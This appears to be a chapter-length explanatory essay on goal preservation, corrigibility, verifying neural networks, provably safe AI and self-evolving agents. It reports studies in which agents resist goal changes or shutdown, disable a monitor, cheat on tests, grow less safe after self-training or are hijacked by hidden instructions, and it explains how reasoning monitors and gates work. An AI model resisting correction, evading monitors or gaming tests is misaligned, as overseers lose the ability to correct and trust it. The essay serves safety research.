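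The same behaviour can serve many goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. By that standard, even a chess program that blunders perfectly achieves the goal of playing the moves it plays. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a robot that fires a laser at anything blue, argues that the robot just follows its program and isn't minimising anything.

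This ambiguity matters when someone wants to improve the program, because a successor should replace the blunders if the goal is to win but keep them if the goal is to play as before.

### Where the gap opens

Most proofs cover only some possible histories. In an orchard where all the fruit is ripe, a robot that values all fruit behaves identically to one that values only ripe fruit, so either would qualify as the other's successor under a proof limited to such orchards. Their behaviour would differ once they encountered unripe fruit. An agent might also conceal such a difference. Hudson (2025) warns in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent may hide behaviour that would lead people to correct it, or pretend to share their aims until it can act on its own.

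Agents with the same values can behave differently. Two gardening robots want to keep the same plant healthy, but one waters it and the other doesn't because it has seen that it rained overnight. A checker that compared their latest actions would find a difference, but one that compared their whole policies might not, because each robot would have done the same as the other if it had made the same observations.

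Comparing whole policies doesn't solve the problem if the successor reasons better. Suppose both robots see the same clouds, but only the successor can tell that rain is coming, so it doesn't water the plant, though the original would have. Requiring exactly equivalent policies would rule out this successor even though its values haven't changed.

The same action can also have a different effect when the world changes. If someone connects the robot's hose to a tank of weedkiller and the robot doesn't notice, an equivalent successor will kill the plant, as the original would have.

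### Why an agent might protect its goal

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency also called goal preservation or *goal-content integrity*. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that values only winning at chess. If someone tries to make it value checkers as well, the robot predicts that it will play less chess. Its current utility function scores that future lower, so the robot resists the change.

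Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes three exceptions to the argument: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, one that takes up too much memory, and a conflict in which an agent gains by adding a desire for retaliation, because this deters attackers. The 2013 article adds that a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative is destruction. In the last two cases, the agent gives up part of its goal because doing so serves the current goal better than refusing.

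### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues make the argument precise for agents that choose their next policy or utility function along with each action. They compare three ways of calculating the value Q of an action:

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[u_{t+1}(h) + γV^π(h)]
- **Ignorant:** Q = E[u_t(h) + γV_t^π(h)]
- **Realistic:** Q = E[u_t(h) + γV_t^{π_{t+1}}(h)]

Here h is the history after the action and the resulting observation, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The subscript t means the agent judges the future by its current utility function. The superscript shows which policy it expects to choose its later actions. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent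 takes into account how self-modification will affect its later choices.

In one published example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add some numbers, suppose it expects to win six of its next ten games, with one point per win and no discounting. If it replaces the function during the first game, it still plays that game normally but loses the other nine.

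| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The paper proves the general version of each row. Replacing the goal with a constant is optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under the *original* utility function, whatever the agent observes.

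The realistic agent's guarantee preserves how good its behaviour is, whereas a compiler's preserves the behaviour itself. The agent may switch between equally good moves, or even adopt another utility function if that leads to equally good choices. The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may act badly in other situations, so a hardware fault that causes one unintended action could take the agent outside the guarantee.

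The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. The agent's beliefs and utility functions may depend on actions and observations, but not on the modifications. An even stronger assumption is that the agent starts with an optimal policy, so it has nothing to gain from a smarter successor and never has to trust one. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. If its utility is the reward it receives, the chess agent could keep its utility function and alter the chess program to report wins.

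### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. The paper concerns *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

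A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she rejects a necessary means to a goal she still has. The paper's answer is that means-rationality permits her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will have lost by the time she fails. The critic responds that she is irrational because she rejects the means, regardless of when the failure happens.

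The critic is right about goals about the future, such as having a blue wall tomorrow. But agents can evaluate the future in different ways. Another commenter contrasts an agent that judges all future states by its present values with one that judges each state by the values it will have at the time. The first has a reason to protect its values, while the second would like to switch to values that are easy to satisfy, much like the hedonistic agent. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but says the argument doesn't predict what an AI system will do.

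### The case for accepting correction

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. Hudson gives three reasons people may need to change an agent's goal: they specified it wrongly, the agent learned something other than what they specified, or they now want something else. An agent is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes made through designated channels.

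Uncertainty about the goal can give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the agent treats a human's decision as evidence about its true objective. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting a well-informed person decide has an expected value of 6, because the person will stop the action whenever it would do harm. But an agent that is already certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting. *The Veto Variable* also notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn the action's value from that source and decide for itself.

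Hudson's method doesn't depend on uncertainty. It first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so the agent has no reason to prevent them in ways that carry one. It then rewards each action with the value the action would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and later rewards don't affect its choice.

In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for taking the detour, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

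| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by going directly and accepting shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. Hudson extends the transformation to successors by penalising actions that create agents without the same property, assuming that the designers know which actions those are.

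Hudson also tested the idea by describing the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code to pass tests that could be passed only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the prompt gave them only the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, but they still cheated in about 92% of cases. They therefore accepted oversight while continuing to pursue a flawed goal.

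*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. Nayebi's design gives the most weight to deferring to people, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and finally doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for disobedience. Nayebi shows that this agent's expected benefit is not negative if its overseers switch it off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown is not harmful on average.

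### Learning better values

People sometimes conclude that their earlier values were mistaken, and they might want an agent to be able to do the same. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because otherwise its future values would lead it away from its present ones.

Supporters of a fixed goal can answer that the goal should refer to something the agent has yet to discover, such as what its owner would want after careful thought. New evidence then changes the agent's view of what is valuable, but not its goal. This answers much of the objection, but someone must still set the rule for what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes, and the agent will protect a mistake in that rule as firmly as any other part of its goal.

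Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argues that human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy to be coherent. He also expects advanced systems to find ways around any part that designers try to make unchangeable. He proposes *metagoals*, which guide how an agent changes its other goals. One of them requires each change to be smaller than the last:

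d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

G(t) is the agent's set of goals at time t, N is the time between comparisons, d measures the distance between two sets of goals, and c is less than 1. If the last change had size 1 and c is 0.5, all later changes add up to less than 1. If c is 0.9, they add up to less than 9.

Goertzel expects random influences to keep the changes from shrinking to zero. He also describes *moderated goal evolution*, in which the agent aims for a set amount of possible change per period. This allows new values to develop gradually but doesn't limit the total change. An agent whose goals move by one unit a year could be 100 units away after a century. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the distance measure can change too.

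Goertzel's argument that such a system converges to a *unique* stable pattern has a gap. The condition compares one agent's successive goals, but uniqueness would require agents with different goals to become more alike. One robot could settle on chess and another on checkers while both obeyed the metagoal. Goertzel describes his mathematics as semi-formal and lists several ways it could fail in practice, such as when the metagoal has too little influence or the distance measure leaves out something important.

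The choice of distance measure matters to people who want stable goals. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a random change or a malicious suggestion. A measure based on wording might place "collect books" and "burn books" close together. Hudson acknowledges that openness to correction carries a related risk, because someone could use it to redirect a beneficial agent towards private interests. A fixed goal protects against such interference, but it also preserves the designers' mistakes.

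### What each side would want proved

| Position | What must stay true of every successor | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Its choices are good by the original utility function | The original goal was wrong |
| Fixed procedure for revising goals | Its goals change only through that procedure, which stays the same | The procedure approves a bad goal |
| Moderated change | Its goals change by no more than a set amount per period | Small changes add up |
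| Openness to correction | It accepts authorised changes and does nothing to prevent them | Someone misuses the authority |

Some of these requirements fit the compiler's methods well. Obeying an authorised shutdown command, for example, is a trace property, like obeying the stop button. The requirement not to *prevent* such commands is harder to express, because an agent might take the detour to the button for an innocent reason. Hudson's definition therefore requires the agent's best actions to be the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive any update.

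A behavioural test could run the agent twice, telling it once that updates will change its goal and once that they won't, and require it to act the same way in both runs until an update arrives. This is a requirement on pairs of runs, like observational determinism, and refinement would preserve it for the same reason. A successor that is more than a refinement would need a new proof. Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A sound checker would therefore reject some corrigible successors, just as it misses some improvements.

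## Can the method be applied to learned systems and human values?

A checker can test whether the file-opening agent obeys a stop button because someone wrote the agent's program in a language with a defined semantics. Most current AI agents instead rely on neural networks, which are long formulas of multiplications, additions and simple functions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets each network's numbers, called *parameters*, by adjusting them until the outputs score well on examples.

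A compiler proof starts from a source program whose semantics defines the intended behaviour, and a specification that people accept. Such a network has neither. Its formula does determine an output for every input, so engineers who translate a trained network for a different chip can treat it as the source program and require the same outputs. But this preserves the network's mistakes too. Before training, engineers have only examples, which don't specify what the network should do with any other input. Semantic preservation would also forbid further training, because its purpose is to change the outputs.

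Even the results of a network's arithmetic depend on the software that runs it, because different software rounds numbers differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between tools that prove or refute statements about networks. The organisers had to settle on one version of the software that runs the networks so that they could judge borderline cases consistently.

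### What verifiers can prove

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for all those inputs, or to find a counterexample. Here is a tiny network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y  = h₁ + h₂
```

Suppose the condition is y ≤ 1. A quick method works out limits for each line in turn. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the condition. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with the roles reversed, so the condition holds. The best tools in the contest combine refined versions of these two steps, *bound propagation* and *branch and bound*. A network with n such max functions could need up to 2ⁿ cases, so its size greatly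 affects how hard it is to verify.

In 2026 the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, settled 3,108.

The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters and labeled photographs. The task was to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph could change its label. Another set of problems used image classifiers that share their basic design, the *transformer*, with language models but had only about 70,000 parameters. Some problems covered every state of a system, such as whether a controller always keeps a machine within safe limits, but those networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and took two to six numbers as input.

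People readily accept the specification for photographs, since a change too small to notice shouldn't turn a stop sign into something else. But each proof covers only small changes to one photograph and doesn't show that the network recognises other stop signs. Proofs can also be hard to obtain. One network, trained to make them possible, labelled 83.5% of a set of test images correctly. When each colour value could change by at most 2/255 of its range, a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for 66.0% of the test images. For a second network, trained for changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

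Language is harder to specify because nobody knows how to define "every sentence with this meaning" mathematically. One set of contest problems concerns small networks that classify messages, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the network then classifies. To approximate all sentences with the same meaning, the designers generated variants of each sentence and took the smallest box containing the numbers for all of them. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

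The verifiers are part of the trusted base. One of the stronger tools gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to supply proofs with their positive answers, which would move the field towards the certificates that compiler researchers use.

### What can be proved about a language model

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes formal verification as currently limited to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite early work toward such proofs for large GPT models.

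Some statements about full-sized models are already provable. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds their probabilities. If it finds two that don't overlap, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the total chance of harm is at least 0.003, regardless of how the search found them.

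This proves a lower limit on how dangerous a model is. A safety guarantee needs an upper limit on the chance of harm, but the tree is too large to search completely. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues therefore use ordinary sampling for the upper limit. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.53% at 99% confidence.

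The specification is also weaker than it looks, because it defines harm as whatever a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a human moderator or another neural network. If it is a neural network, both the program and the specification are products of training, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the bound.

### The case for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people should extend the method anyway, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. As with a compiler's certificates, people could check a proof without trusting the AI system that found it. The paper cites a checker for standard mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python.

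They don't expect to verify today's large networks directly, which they consider too messy inside. Instead, networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with a proof attached. One route is *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what computations a trained network performs. Where the code's output differed from the network's, someone would need a specification to decide which was right.

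Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones. AI agents have since written whole compilers with their proofs, so these steps now look much more feasible. They wanted writing the specification to remain a human task, with AI assistance. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before attempting ones like "don't drive humanity extinct".

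Their plan also covers hardware. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. A drone, for example, would fly only with a proof that the flight complied with the rule. *Meta-contracts* would govern changes to the contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. They resemble Milawa's rule for replacing its checker, except that the highest meta-contract might have to express basic human values.

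A related proposal by David Dalrymple and others, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification. The world model serves the same purpose as a language's semantics in a compiler proof, because it defines what each action can lead to.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, grew out of this proposal. The research lab Ink & Switch publishes a notebook on the work, mostly about how to write world models. One entry extends *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, so that tokens carry data that can change continuously and events can happen at random. Its examples are an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Another entry presents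 an experimental programming language and proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. The notebook recommends supply chains as a testing ground because their decisions depend on one another and mistakes are costly. Supply chains are also easier to specify than most human concerns, since a delivery either arrives on time or doesn't.

### Where critics disagree

Andrew Dickson and other critics doubt that formal methods can do some of what this vision seems to need, such as determining which DNA sequences are dangerous. A proof that a sequence is harmless would require a model of what the resulting organism does in a human body. If the model were wrong, the proof would not show that the sequence is harmless, even if a computer had checked every step.

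Omohundro replied that the critics had the claim backwards. He and Tegmark say that if a system actually guarantees a property, then a proof exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where practical. They don't say that formal methods can find rules to guarantee any safety property one might want.

In support, Omohundro cites Gödel's completeness theorem, but that theorem covers only statements that follow from a given set of axioms, and some true statements about programs don't. His more convincing, practical answer is that designers can avoid depending on facts they can't prove. For example, if nobody can predict how long a search will take, the program can stop it after a fixed time and switch to a safe fallback.

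He also accepts that proofs can't prevent physical failures. Engineers can only limit how likely these failures are and how much damage they do. Where a safety argument needs an unproved assumption about physics, he would add it as an axiom, as cryptographers do when they assume that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The assumption then becomes part of the trusted base, and he warns that a powerful adversary might find a way to violate it.

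Much of this disagreement is about scope. A critic can accept proofs about login credentials and still reject proofs about DNA. Omohundro doesn't promise proofs about DNA in his reply, but the 2023 paper goes further and describes hypothetical biochemical design systems that produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Whether anyone can model the human body well enough for that is a question of fact, and so is whether AI tools can turn a capable network into readable code without losing what made it useful. On both questions, a single convincing example would count for more than further argument.

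The two sides also differ on how well people can manage without proofs. Omohundro thinks complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Testing can show that failures are rare in normal use, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs that cause them.

### How learned agents change without proofs

Experiments with self-improving agents give some support to Omohundro's pessimism, even when no attacker is involved. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on practice tasks chosen in response to its failures. On a set of risky tasks, it completed the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before this training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving fraudulent websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving "prove you are human" tests. The retrained agent also helped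 insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, which the original agent had refused to do.

Safety can decline even when the practice material is harmless. Another group of models trained on coding problems they had set themselves. One of them refused 31.3% of requests for harmful code before this training and only 0.6% afterwards. A related model's share of safe responses on a general safety test fell from 64% to 59.5%, and extra safety training then raised it to 62.75%.

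An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems and keep notes on what had worked. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material and decide independently raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

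Probabilistic refinement would have ruled out this change. If refusing a harmful request scores 1 and complying scores 0, the average score fell from 0.994 to 0.544. But that comparison requires a semantics that gives the probability of refusal for every request, and for a language model people can only estimate those probabilities from samples.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) found similar problems with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents acted as personal assistants and could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to ordinary feedback. On 720 later tests, the revised agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. The revised agents also behaved unsafely in 316 tests, while the unchanged agents never did.

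That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that only the revised agents would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the revised agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged agents 24%. This comparison is fairer, although the search shaped these tests too.

The failures show how a change that makes sense in one situation can cause problems in others. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. GPT 5.6 Luna often strengthened safety rules for a narrow situation while giving safety less weight outside it. Developers hope that safety training will carry over to situations it didn't cover, including those that arise after an agent has changed itself, but in these experiments it did so only partly.

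Other studies found similar results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe after gathering experience only from harmless tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), letting agents write reusable skills made them more useful in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. The agents in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) became easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read, but they kept completing their main tasks, so users may not notice the change. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts adapting again.

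### Proving the parts around the network

Designers can avoid the need for a proof about the network by limiting what it can do. Suppose a language model reads the owner's messages and decides which files it needs, but can open them only by sending requests to the original file-opening agent. That agent becomes a gate, G. The network is part of its context, K, and the theorem to prove is

for every K: K[G] ⊨ the revocation rule

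This is the same robust guarantee that protected a program from malicious plug-ins, with the network in place of the plug-in. K can be any program, so the theorem still holds after any amount of retraining, and nobody has to understand the new parameters. The guarantee requires that every route to the files passes through the gate and that the network can't alter the gate or its list of permissions. In the authorisation experiment, where the rewriter was allowed to edit the permission check, rewritten programs began to act without permission.

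Designers could prove today that many such limits hold. A gate can cap how much money an agent spends in a day, restrict whom the agent may write to, require a person's confirmation before the agent deletes anything, and block all further actions once someone presses a stop button. These are all safety properties of events the gate can observe.

The failures in SEABench give a rough idea of how much this would cover. Das and colleagues sorted their tests into four equal groups by type of harm, and the failure rates imply the following counts. The last column is an estimate of what a gate could do.

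| Type of harm | Failures | Could a gate prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without the required authorisation, confirmation or safety checks | 81 | Largely, if the gate enforces the requirement |
| Carrying information or rules into the wrong setting | 81 | Sometimes, if someone has defined the settings |
| Disclosing more than the task needs | 73 | Sometimes, if someone has labelled the records |
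| Presenting guesses as facts | 81 | No |

A gate could therefore reliably address about a quarter of these failures, and some of the rest if people did a lot of labelling. It can't stop the agent from presenting guesses as facts, because a false sentence can go to the same permitted recipient as a true one.

Designers have to rely on weaker methods for failures that a gate can't catch. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor worked less well when the fault was inside a tool the agent had written, because the reasoning could look harmless.

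A gate also only restricts what the agent can do, so achieving the goal still depends on the network. The owner of the files wants the agent to find the right document, summarise it honestly and notice when a request makes no sense. Every theorem about the gate would still hold if the network opened only permitted files but always chose the wrong ones.
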